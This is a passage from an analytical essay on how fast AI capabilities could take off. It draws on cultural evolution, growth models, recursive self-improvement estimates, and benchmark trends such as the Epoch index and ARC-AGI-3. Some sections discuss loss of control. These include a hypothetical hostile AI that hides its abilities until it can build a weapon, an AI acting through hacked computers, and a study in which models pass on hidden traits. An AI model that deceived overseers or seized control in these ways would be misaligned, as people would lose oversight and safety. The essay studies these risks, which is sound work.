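This threshold is partly arithmetic. An event that is not a loss usually adds a trait, so the number of traits grows if losses make up less than half of events and shrinks if they make up more. Lewis and Laland also varied the rates independently, and loss still mattered most. But the threshold of one half comes from how they built the model, and nobody has measured the corresponding rate in any real species.

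An even simpler model separates the size of the gain from its speed. Suppose a group starts with no techniques. Each generation, it keeps a fixed share of its techniques, adds another 5% of its stock by improving and combining existing ones, and invents one from scratch.

| Share kept each generation | Techniques after 100 generations | Techniques after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 20 |
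| 94% | 63 | 100 |
| 95% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 96% | 170 | 2.1 million |

Below 95% accuracy, losses eventually cancel out gains and the stock levels off, while above 95% it grows exponentially. One extra percentage point of accuracy therefore makes the stock about 2,000 times larger after 1,000 generations, or roughly 25,000 years. After 100 generations, it is less than twice as large, so an observer might not notice that the group had crossed a threshold. This supports a version of the jump claim but not the pace claim.

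No real society could follow the last row for long, because people have limited time to learn techniques. Models of this kind also treat the accuracy of copying as a single number, although the same person might copy a song perfectly and a boat badly. Charbonneau (2019) argues in *Understanding Cultural Fidelity* that researchers have no common scale for measuring this accuracy, and that their rankings of species rest more on intuition than on data.

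Copying accuracy can also depend on what is being copied. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, baboons reproduced patterns of squares on a touchscreen, and each baboon's answer became the pattern the next baboon saw. The patterns became more regular along the chain, and the baboons made fewer mistakes.

A failure to copy doesn't usually end a tradition either. A learner with two teachers, each giving an independent 90% chance of success, has a 99% chance of learning from at least one. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that learners who combine copying with trial and error may preserve a behaviour better than exact imitators, because conditions change. These backups make the real relationship less steep than the chain formula suggests.

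Few species copy one another accurately, which is odd if accurate copying is so valuable. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* offers an explanation from another simulation. When the simulated animals already learned a great deal from one another, social learning and large brains evolved under many conditions once copying was more than about 85% accurate. When most animals started out learning alone, copying had to be nearly 100% accurate. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) also finds that less accurate copying does well when skills are simple and problems are easy, which could explain why social learning is common but cumulative culture is rare.

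This supports Christiano's side of the argument about selection, because the first animal to copy accurately gains little when its neighbours know hardly anything worth copying.

### The sharp left turn and Pope's reply

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that AI development would take a "sharp left turn", when AI systems would start to work very well in areas far beyond their training. This would let them reshape the world "in the way that humans reshape the world and chimps don't". He also predicted that their alignment, meaning the match between what they pursue and what people want, would not carry over to those areas.

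People who defend the prediction often point out that human brains took millions of years to evolve but then produced science and industry much faster. By analogy, a training process might slowly build an AI whose own learning then outpaces that process.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks this misunderstands why humans sped up. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he points out that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Only genes reach the next generation, and selection changes them slightly each time. Culture let each generation also pass on some of what it had learned.

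Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, brains improved smoothly, and the sudden gain came when culture began to preserve what people learned.

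Pope argues that AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and what the model learns stays in its parameters, also called weights. They don't delete the result after a billion steps of training and keep only a slight change to the design. Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope replies that each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model uses five times as much as the one before, for example, all the earlier models together used only a quarter as much as the newest, so recovering all of that computing power would be a modest gain.

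The figure of 100,000 should not be taken literally, because nobody knows how one update in a brain compares with one generation of natural selection. The archaeological record also fits badly with a channel that opened all at once. Early toolmakers may have learned from one another, but they kept to the same methods for hundreds of thousands of years. If Pope is right about the mechanism, the channel must have been very narrow at first.

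Pope's account is compatible with part of the jump claim. Something in hominin minds had to change before culture could accumulate, and that change may have been small. But his account undermines the inference that the same thing will happen to machines, since a gain from removing a bottleneck can recur only where there is a similar bottleneck.

He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out new data that taught them useful skills. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and easier to study beforehand in existing systems. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in a revised version of the analogy. He traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much AIs will learn on their own and how closely people will supervise them, and is mostly pessimistic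 himself.

### What machines have inherited and what they could still gain

Early hominins had little culture worth copying, whereas language models start with books, scientific papers and computer code that people took thousands of years to produce. Developers reward the models from the beginning for using this material, and larger models have used it progressively better. If culture explains most of the human jump, machines may already have made the equivalent gain, spread over many models.

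However, a model can have access to human knowledge without being able to do science. Its ability to use that knowledge could still improve suddenly, and if it only absorbs what humans know, it has not yet added anything new. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human data is approaching its limits. They expect the next large gains to come from AIs that learn continually from the results of their own actions.

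This points to a bottleneck that Pope underrates in the comparison. A model in ordinary use can learn within a conversation, but its weights normally stay fixed, so what it learned is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, a form of culture that is a poor substitute for practice.

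If AIs could keep what they learned at work, they could share it in ways that humans cannot. A person needs years to teach a skill, and the pupil learns it imperfectly, but a computer can copy a model's weights exactly. If 100,000 copies each worked for one day, they would gain about 270 years of experience, and in principle every copy could have all of it the next morning. Patel thinks such a system might quickly become superintelligent even if its algorithms didn't improve further. *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same year, describes a model whose developers update its weights every day.

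The size of the gain depends on how much learning is currently lost. Suppose a company uses as much computing power to run a model as it did to train it. If the model learned from all of that activity, the computing that contributes to its abilities would double, which is far less than a 100,000-fold increase. This comparison could understate the gain, because a model can learn things from real work that nobody has written down, or overstate it, because thousands of copies would often learn the same lesson.

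Experiments in 2025 produced early and imperfect versions of these channels. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then update its weights with them. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it began to forget earlier ones. AI also made a small improvement to its own training when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, which uses language models to improve computer programs, found a change that cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%.

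Patel expects companies to release flawed forms of continual learning well before they perfect it, which would give people some warning. But that warning might not reveal everything the AIs were passing on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers that didn't mention them. They then trained a second copy of the same original model on those lists. It named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins.

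## How growth in an economy differs from evolution

Cultural learning is one reason human progress was faster than natural selection. AI development also differs from evolution because AI companies work inside an economy. They sell what they build, raise money on what they expect to build next, and depend on suppliers for chips and electricity. Most of this has no close counterpart in natural selection. Each difference affects how suddenly control of the world could change hands, though not always in the same direction.

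### What each process selects, and how gains spread

Buyers pay for even a weak version of a useful skill, whereas natural selection left technological skill undeveloped for millions of years. Christiano argues that this makes sudden jumps in usefulness less likely in an economy. This difference does much less to prevent a sudden change of control, because few customers want an AI that can seize control.

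AI companies also select some abilities for their own use. A model that speeds up AI research is valuable to its developer even if nobody else buys it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish these narrow capabilities from broad ones that raise output in the wider economy. They think progress may accelerate first at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster. A sudden change is more likely than it was in human evolution because developers select directly for the skill that produces better AI, whereas hominins could not redesign their children's brains.

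The two processes also differ in how improvements reach rivals. Except through occasional interbreeding, a useful mutation stays within one species, and gorillas could not copy the human brain even if they would have benefited greatly from it. Companies copy each other's products, hire each other's staff and buy what they cannot copy. Robin Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity* adds that most small improvements come from the people who build and use a thing rather than from research laboratories, so wide use leads to further improvements.

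Companies can copy one another's advances, which makes it less likely that one company will suddenly control everyone else, but copying takes time. If AI doubles in capability every year, a company three months ahead has a lead of 19%, but if it doubles every month, the lead is eightfold. Copying also doesn't help people keep up with AI, because they can't install a better algorithm in their own brains. A hundred firms with equally good AI might keep one another in check while humans made fewer and fewer of the decisions in all of them.

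### Investment and scarce complements

In an economy, investors will fund growth for returns they expect years later. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies finance most of their spending this way rather than from revenue. Evolution has no equivalent of this investment, so selection removes a larger brain unless its benefits make up for the extra energy it uses within a few lifetimes.

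Christiano builds an argument on this in *Takeoff Speeds*. If a company could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much to train one that merely transformed it, and made enormous profits for six months. He concludes that the weaker system should appear first. Discussing the essay with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky doubted that half the money would buy anything like half the effect. He pointed out that no company built 90% of Amazon's website and ended up with 10% of its market value. He also expected research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale.

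Christiano is probably right that heavy investment leaves fewer easy improvements to be found, which makes a break in the trend less likely. But money can be redirected much faster than genes spread, so people have less time to respond to the progress it funds. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A mutation with a 3% advantage, by contrast, would take hundreds of generations to spread.

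Scarce complements, the other things an improvement needs before it is useful, slow economic growth. Hanson's essay gives the example of radical nanotechnology, which would mainly lower the cost of the equipment used in manufacturing, then less than 10% of the US economy. If the cost of a tenth of the economy fell to zero, the total saving would be a tenth.

AI research has the same problem. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each cost 50 dollars, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from 100 dollars to 50.50, and further gains on the cheaper step save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress is quick until the unimproved step makes up most of the cost. Experiments may be such a step, since they took around 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs took about 10%. Progress also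 depends on electricity and permission to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects.

These limits make explosive growth less likely and let people withhold things an AI would need. They protect less well against a loss of control. An AI working through computers it had broken into would not seek planning permission, so that requirement would not restrain it, although it would still need electricity and machines.

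### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson thinks the human rise and the great economic transitions belong to one series. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes two million years of world output as a few long periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. Nobody recorded output in the Stone Age, so he infers it from population estimates, assuming that most people lived close to subsistence. The table gives the doubling times from his preferred model.

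| Mode | What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal evolution | Largest brain size | 34 million years | Not applicable |
| Foraging | World output | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | World output | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | World output | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The last doubling time is the one industry would reach after fully displacing the older mode. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote because, in his model, the transition was still under way.

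In this scheme, the important event in human prehistory is the start of a population that doubled about nine times in two million years, rather than the appearance of a particular kind of brain. Hanson's later post, *Outside View of Singularity*, lists animal brains, humans, farming and industry as four cases in which faster growth began with little warning, and the arrival of AI would be a fifth.

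If so, the gains should spread widely, as they did from farming and industry. According to the IEEE Spectrum essay, large systems improve more smoothly than their parts, and the world economy has the most parts. Between 1950 and 2003, no single technology visibly changed the growth of world output. Farming spread so slowly that, as *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* notes, foraging societies survived until recently in large parts of the Americas, Africa and Asia and throughout Australia and the Arctic.

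However, a gain can spread widely without reaching everyone. Hanson's model includes a measure of how far each new mode replaces the old one. By that measure, farming mostly replaced foraging, which makes sense because both needed the same land and labour, while industry and farming complemented each other. Foragers whose land became fields did not necessarily share in the growth.

AI could resemble either transition. Hanson writes that machines have so far raised the value of human work more than they have replaced it, but that machines nearly as capable as humans could take over a huge range of jobs after one small improvement. Most income would then go to the owners of land and machines. He expects people to live comfortably on a small part of that wealth, which assumes that the law still protects their property.

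Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky also depends on biology. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him. The evidence so far is mixed. Neuron counts suggest that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, while some genetic findings suggest a new design.

### How far three transitions can support a forecast

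If the next speed-up is as large as one of the last three, world output will soon double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate, but most of the precision comes from one debatable case.

Suppose the speed-ups are random draws from a single log-normal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by multiples. Using only the two economic transitions, to farming and to industry, the 95% prediction interval for the next mode of growth runs from about half the speed of industrial growth to nearly 70,000 times its speed. Adding the change from brain growth to foraging narrows the interval to between 40 and 760 times the speed of industrial growth. The narrower interval depends almost entirely on that added case, even though it compares the size of animals' brains with the size of an economy. The calculation also assumes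 that another transition will happen.

The forecast also depends on the choice of model. A second model in Hanson's paper, which adds up four exponential curves, fits the past almost as well as the preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%, but it splits the industrial revolution into two stages. That adds two much smaller speed-ups to the list, and the forecast for the next doubling time then ranges from 0.05 to 4 years. The longest of these times is about 160 times the shortest forecast from the preferred model.

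Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The simple sum implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred model implied 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The simple sum did respectably, but the test was of growth within an era, which is easier to predict than the start of a new one.

The preferred model has also fared badly since. It puts the crossover from the old mode to the new one in 2020, when growth should have been about halfway between the two rates, or almost 6% a year. World output has been growing at roughly half that rate. (The later essay contains a slip of its own: dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months, and not the "week to a month" it states.)

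Growth might not come in separate modes at all. As *A note on historical economic growth* points out, the modern period could instead be part of one continuous acceleration. Hanson tried a smooth accelerating curve and found an average error of 10%, with output becoming infinite in 2004. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, which extends this line of work, observes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but says that nobody can be sure the present one will. (Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy.)

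All such models rely on poor data for the distant past. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that its conclusions do not seem sensitive to the disputed estimates from before 10,000 BC. Hanson's doubling time for foraging is much more vulnerable to errors in the data, because he has only two population estimates for that whole period. In a later version of his paper, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

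Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson, argues that growth has sped up greatly before, for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to rule out another acceleration. Three transitions are enough to support that conclusion, but not to predict when another acceleration would happen or how fast growth would become.

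Davidson also argues that AI could cause explosive growth by replacing workers, because output could then buy more machines, which would produce more output, without waiting for more people to be born. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in one assumption can reverse what such models predict. Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to a power α. If α is slightly below one, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly above one, output grows toward infinity.

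This objection is good against infinite growth but weaker against growth fast enough to matter. When capital expands a thousandfold, the growth rate falls by only 29% if α is 0.95 and rises by 41% if α is 1.05. People living through either expansion would have trouble telling whether α was above or below 1.

### The world-output test

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, like Hanson's modes, is based on how fast world output doubles. The takeoff is slow if output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling (growth of 9% a year) before any two-year doubling (41% a year).

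The table shows two invented paths, both starting from an output of 100.

| Year | Gradual path: growth | Gradual path: output | Late break: growth | Late break: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 106 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 12% | 119 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 24% | 147 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 48% | 218 | 10% | 120 |
| 5 | 100% | 436 | 100% | 240 |

The gradual path counts as slow because output more than doubles in the four years before the final leap. A government on that path would have perhaps two years between the first clearly abnormal growth figures and an economy growing by 50% a year. On the other path, it would see only one year of abnormal growth.

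In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky says that growth will probably stay at about 5% a year until a machine kills everyone within seconds. He thinks laws and habits keep output close to its trend, whatever technology makes possible. He argues that open borders and more house-building could already raise output a great deal, but governments restrict migration and construction, so they would also restrict AIs that build houses. A company can design a vaccine in a day, but the approvals take far longer. An AI that built what it needed outside the market would avoid these restrictions and delays.

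A deceptive AI could also keep economic output down. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical hostile AI whose IQ doubles every six months. Its IQ has reached 200 and it needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. During that year the economy would grow less than the AI's real abilities allowed, and then the change would come suddenly.

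Yudkowsky's reply identifies a weakness in the test as a warning of AI takeover. A takeover changes who makes the decisions, and output doesn't measure that because it only measures what people buy and sell. A four-year doubling of output would be a strong warning, but not seeing one would be only slightly reassuring.

Christiano concedes part of this. He says a hard takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day become willing. He also prefers to track the speed of the AI field as a whole, which is closer to the danger. He argues that AI will at some point double that speed, and might double it again after six months and again after another three. Planning rules for houses would not hide such a change. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can measure real progress in AI well enough to do this.

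### A takeoff that is continuous and still fast

In 2023 Davidson tried to calculate how long a continuous takeoff would last. His *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* models the period from an AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, measured by economic value, to one that could do all of it. AI takes over one task after another as "effective compute" grows. Effective compute is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Each newly automated task frees people and money to improve hardware and software, so the next task is automated sooner.

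Davidson guessed that the final system would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, and his median estimate for the whole transition was around three years. More recent figures show why this estimate is so short. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which would close a 10,000-fold gap in 3.4 years even without any help from AI. No single step in the model is sudden, but the first and final systems could arrive in consecutive parliamentary terms.

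Davidson's framework lets better algorithms make up for a shortage of computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) later found that much algorithmic progress has helped large training runs far more than small ones, so algorithms and computing power are not fully interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute.

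If A and T both start at 1 and automated researchers make the algorithms 100 times better, capability does not change, whereas in a simple A × T model it would rise 100-fold. If the company then obtains ten times as much compute, capability rises 100-fold in one step. A shortage of chips could therefore delay a takeoff and make it steeper when the chips arrive. Cunningham and colleagues say the evidence could also mean that researchers found algorithms that suit large runs simply because they were planning large runs.

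Later work also treats the feedback as a network of loops. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which several loops together produce acceleration that none would produce alone. In a simplified version, a research loop with a strength of 0.6 would fade without other loops, and so would a loop of 0.5 in which AI revenue pays for more chips and data. Their combined strength of 1.1 is enough for acceleration. Loops that run through the economy are slower, however, because earning money and building factories takes time. The newer models therefore give reasons to expect both a longer and a shorter takeoff than Davidson's estimate of three years, and they have not produced an agreed replacement for it.

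### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the research loop is now. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if AI can keep speeding up its own improvement without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research gain per unit of AI capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

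They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. From data on past models, they estimate the last number at about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

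The estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey of Anthropic's engineers, who reported being about four times as productive with Claude. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the index. If AI gave no help at the start of that period, a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain. With the fourfold gain, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, so the loop adds to progress but would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips.

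The paper describes this as a rough calculation, and it is especially sensitive to the estimate of how quickly algorithms improve. The paper also lists other estimates of that rate. The next table recalculates the threshold for some of them, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
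| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. But the fourfold figure is very likely too high, as the authors say. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain is about 4% a point, which is less than the required gain in every row. People also judge their own productivity badly. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

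So the evidence suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration has not yet begun, but it doesn't rule out one starting soon. Cunningham and colleagues think the research gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a 2025 METR study, the median estimate of the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong records. The companies have the most useful missing evidence, but they publish little about how they divide their research spending or how many of their advances come from AI.

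### Why firms adopt slowly while AI improves quickly

AI has had much less effect outside the laboratories. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) discusses figures from the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which show the share of firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in nearly five more years. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. For output to double in four years, as in Christiano's scenario, it would have to grow by more than 20 times that amount each year.

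AI itself can still progress rapidly, because its capabilities depend on a few companies that can use a new model as soon as it works, but economic output depends on millions of firms that have to buy the model, check it, retrain their staff and satisfy regulators. Factory owners faced a similar delay with electricity. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but as the economist Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), American manufacturers saw large gains only in the 1920s, after they had redesigned their factories around small electric motors.

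Complements limit the gain within each firm too. Suppose AI does 30% of a firm's work ten times faster. A job that took 100 hours now takes 73, so output per hour rises by 37%. If the AI did its share a thousand times faster, the gain would still be only 43%, because people would spend 70 hours on the rest. If 22% of firms of equal size all made the first gain, total output would rise by about 8% over the years they took to reorganise. National statistics also miss some of the benefit, since many people would pay more for a chatbot than it costs them.

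Slow adoption gives AI fewer ways to seize control of banks, ports and power stations, because it runs few of them, and people who have not yet reorganised their work around AI can still manage without it. Slow adoption offers much less protection against a loss of control that begins inside an AI company, where AI systems already write code and run experiments. Faster adoption would make the change easier to see in the output figures, but AI would also run more of the economy.

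## Whether AI progress so far has been sudden

Most firms adopt AI slowly, so economic output is a poor measure of how suddenly AI is improving. Test scores are a better measure, and developers publish dozens with each new model. People with different explanations for the rise of Homo sapiens expect different trends in those scores in the years before AGI.

| Explanation of the human case | Expected AI measurements before AGI | What would count against it |
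|---|---|---|
| Evolution was not selecting for technology (Christiano) | Measures that developers care about stay near their trends | One release lands years above trend on such a measure |
| A small change in minds crossed a threshold (Yudkowsky) | Almost any pattern below the threshold, then a very large gain | AI takes over most human work in many modest steps |
| Brains have a simple core that language models lack (Byrnes) | Language models improve or level off until another design overtakes them | Language models reach AGI without a new design |
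| Culture began to preserve what individuals learned (Pope) | Very large gains only if AIs start to keep or share far more of what they learn | A very large gap opens without any such change |

All four explanations allow for both steady improvement so far and a sudden rise on a single test. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that progress would be very fast once machines matched people at everything. If one release landed several years above trend on a measure that companies had long been trying to raise, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's view. The strongest evidence against Yudkowsky's would be AI taking over nearly all human work in small steps, but nobody can observe that until AGI is close.

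### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts measures each jump in a technology by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, which allows comparisons between technologies as different as bridges and explosives. It finds that jumps of more than about ten years are rare, at least on measures that people naturally track and want to improve.

The fuller count in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* seems to contradict this. It examined 38 trends from 21 case studies and found that 20 contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained a jump of at least a century. But the researchers had collected cases that looked potentially discontinuous, so the proportion doesn't show how common jumps are in technology generally. Many of the jumps also depend on how one extends the earlier trend. Only ten of the 63 events behind them were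 clearly a century or more ahead of the earlier trend.

The usual example of a sudden jump in technology is the atomic bomb, which in 1945 released thousands of times more energy than the same weight of TNT. Such cases show that a technology can improve suddenly, but not that any particular technology is likely to.

Ten years is also a strange standard for a field that moves as fast as AI. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have recently gained about 15 points a year. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be 150 points, more than six times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Even a two-year jump would exceed that difference and could leave people very little time to react.

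### The Epoch index

Epoch AI sets the scale of the index by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). It estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a later analysis, the rate since September 2024 is 14 points a year.

The best score in June 2026 was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September, scored 167, according to Epoch's page on the model. At 15 points a year, that 4.5-point gain would take 0.30 years, and it took 0.24. The next table makes the same comparison for two other steps.

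| Step | Points gained | Earlier rate per year | Years of progress | Years that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini (June to September 2024) | 6.6 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra (June to September 2026) | 4.5 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 (September to November 2026) | 6.4 | 15 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Astra was less than a month ahead of the trend, or about one index point. Epoch re-estimates its scores as it adds data, which alone can change a model's score by up to a point. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, is 153.99 in one Epoch table and 153.06 in a later one. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is also more than six points wide, so Astra's lead over the trend can't be distinguished from noise.

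The November step is larger, about three months ahead of trend. It relies on a score of 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 that the commentator thezvi relayed in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Part of the step could again be re-estimation. Over the 15 months since GPT-5, the index has risen by almost 19 points a year, so progress may be speeding up. But even the November step is far smaller than one year of progress.

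OpenAI's o1-mini was among the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It arrived about seven months ahead of the old trend, the biggest lead in the table. The change of pace mattered more, because three years at 15 points a year add 45 points, compared with 24 at the old pace of 8. A method that looks for jumps in the score can easily miss such a change, since the score has not yet moved when the pace picks up. Epoch says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, though it estimates that the acceleration began in April 2024, five months before the first of them came out.

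Combining many tests also hides jumps on individual ones. If one test out of forty goes from 0 to 100%, a simple average of all forty rises by only 2.5 points. Epoch's method is more complicated but has a similar smoothing effect. The index is therefore good evidence that AI has not leapt ahead at everything at once, but it could easily miss a jump in a single ability.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize, which made the games, tested them on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. The score depends on solving levels and on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical person.

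AI systems scored almost nothing on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on ARC Prize's Standard harness, software that connects every company's model to the test through the same minimal interface. Between March and September, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, a figure from ARC Prize that Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) relays, and ARC Prize's *Results* gives two scores from July. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 79%, according to thezvi.

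| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 1 to 199 |
| Start of June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1 to 66 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 1 to 12 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 3.8 to 1 |

The size of this jump in years depends almost entirely on how one extends the earlier trend. From March to the start of June, the best score rose by one percentage point. If it had kept rising in a straight line, reaching Astra's 62.7% would have taken more than a decade. It took three months, so by this measure the jump would belong among AI Impacts' historic cases. But the odds had tripled from March to the start of June, and if they had kept tripling at that pace, the best model would have reached 62.7% in under a year. By that measure, the jump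 is well under a year.

Neither number is very reliable, because the benchmark had existed for only a few months. AI Impacts faced a similar question when some people called AlphaZero's success at several games with one system a discontinuity. The group asked whether anyone had previously been trying to do well on that measure, and said that a substantial jump on a measure that had already attracted effort would make it expect more jumps near AGI. ARC-AGI-3 was too new to be such a measure.

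### How steady improvement can look like a leap

An ability can improve steadily while a test score rises suddenly, because many tests give credit only when every step in a long sequence is correct. If a single mistake fails the task, and each generation of models halves the chance of a mistake at each step, the success rate on a long task can go from near zero to more than half within a few generations.

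| Chance of a mistake at each step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 77% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 94% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 97% | 73% |

The models in the two columns are the same. Someone testing them on short tasks would see gentle progress, while someone testing them on long tasks would see almost no ability and then, two or three generations later, a great deal. (The last column looks much like the ARC-AGI-3 scores, but only because 50 steps is a convenient choice. In a real game a player can often recover from a mistake.)

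Within individual games, ARC Prize found a more abrupt, "binary-like pattern". A leading model that figures out how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to solve some games with far more actions than people need. If models come to understand each game all at once, but different games at different times, their overall score will still pass through intermediate values.

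ARC Prize's results also show that models with similar scores on older tests can score very differently on a newer one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on the first ARC benchmark and were about two points apart on the second. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling scored 2.6%. The list of results does not give the harness (the software used to run the model) for each score, so different harnesses may explain part of the gap.

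The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. On the Standard harness, a model has only the notes it chose to write down. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness, and admits that TNW did the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing its history tripled its score.

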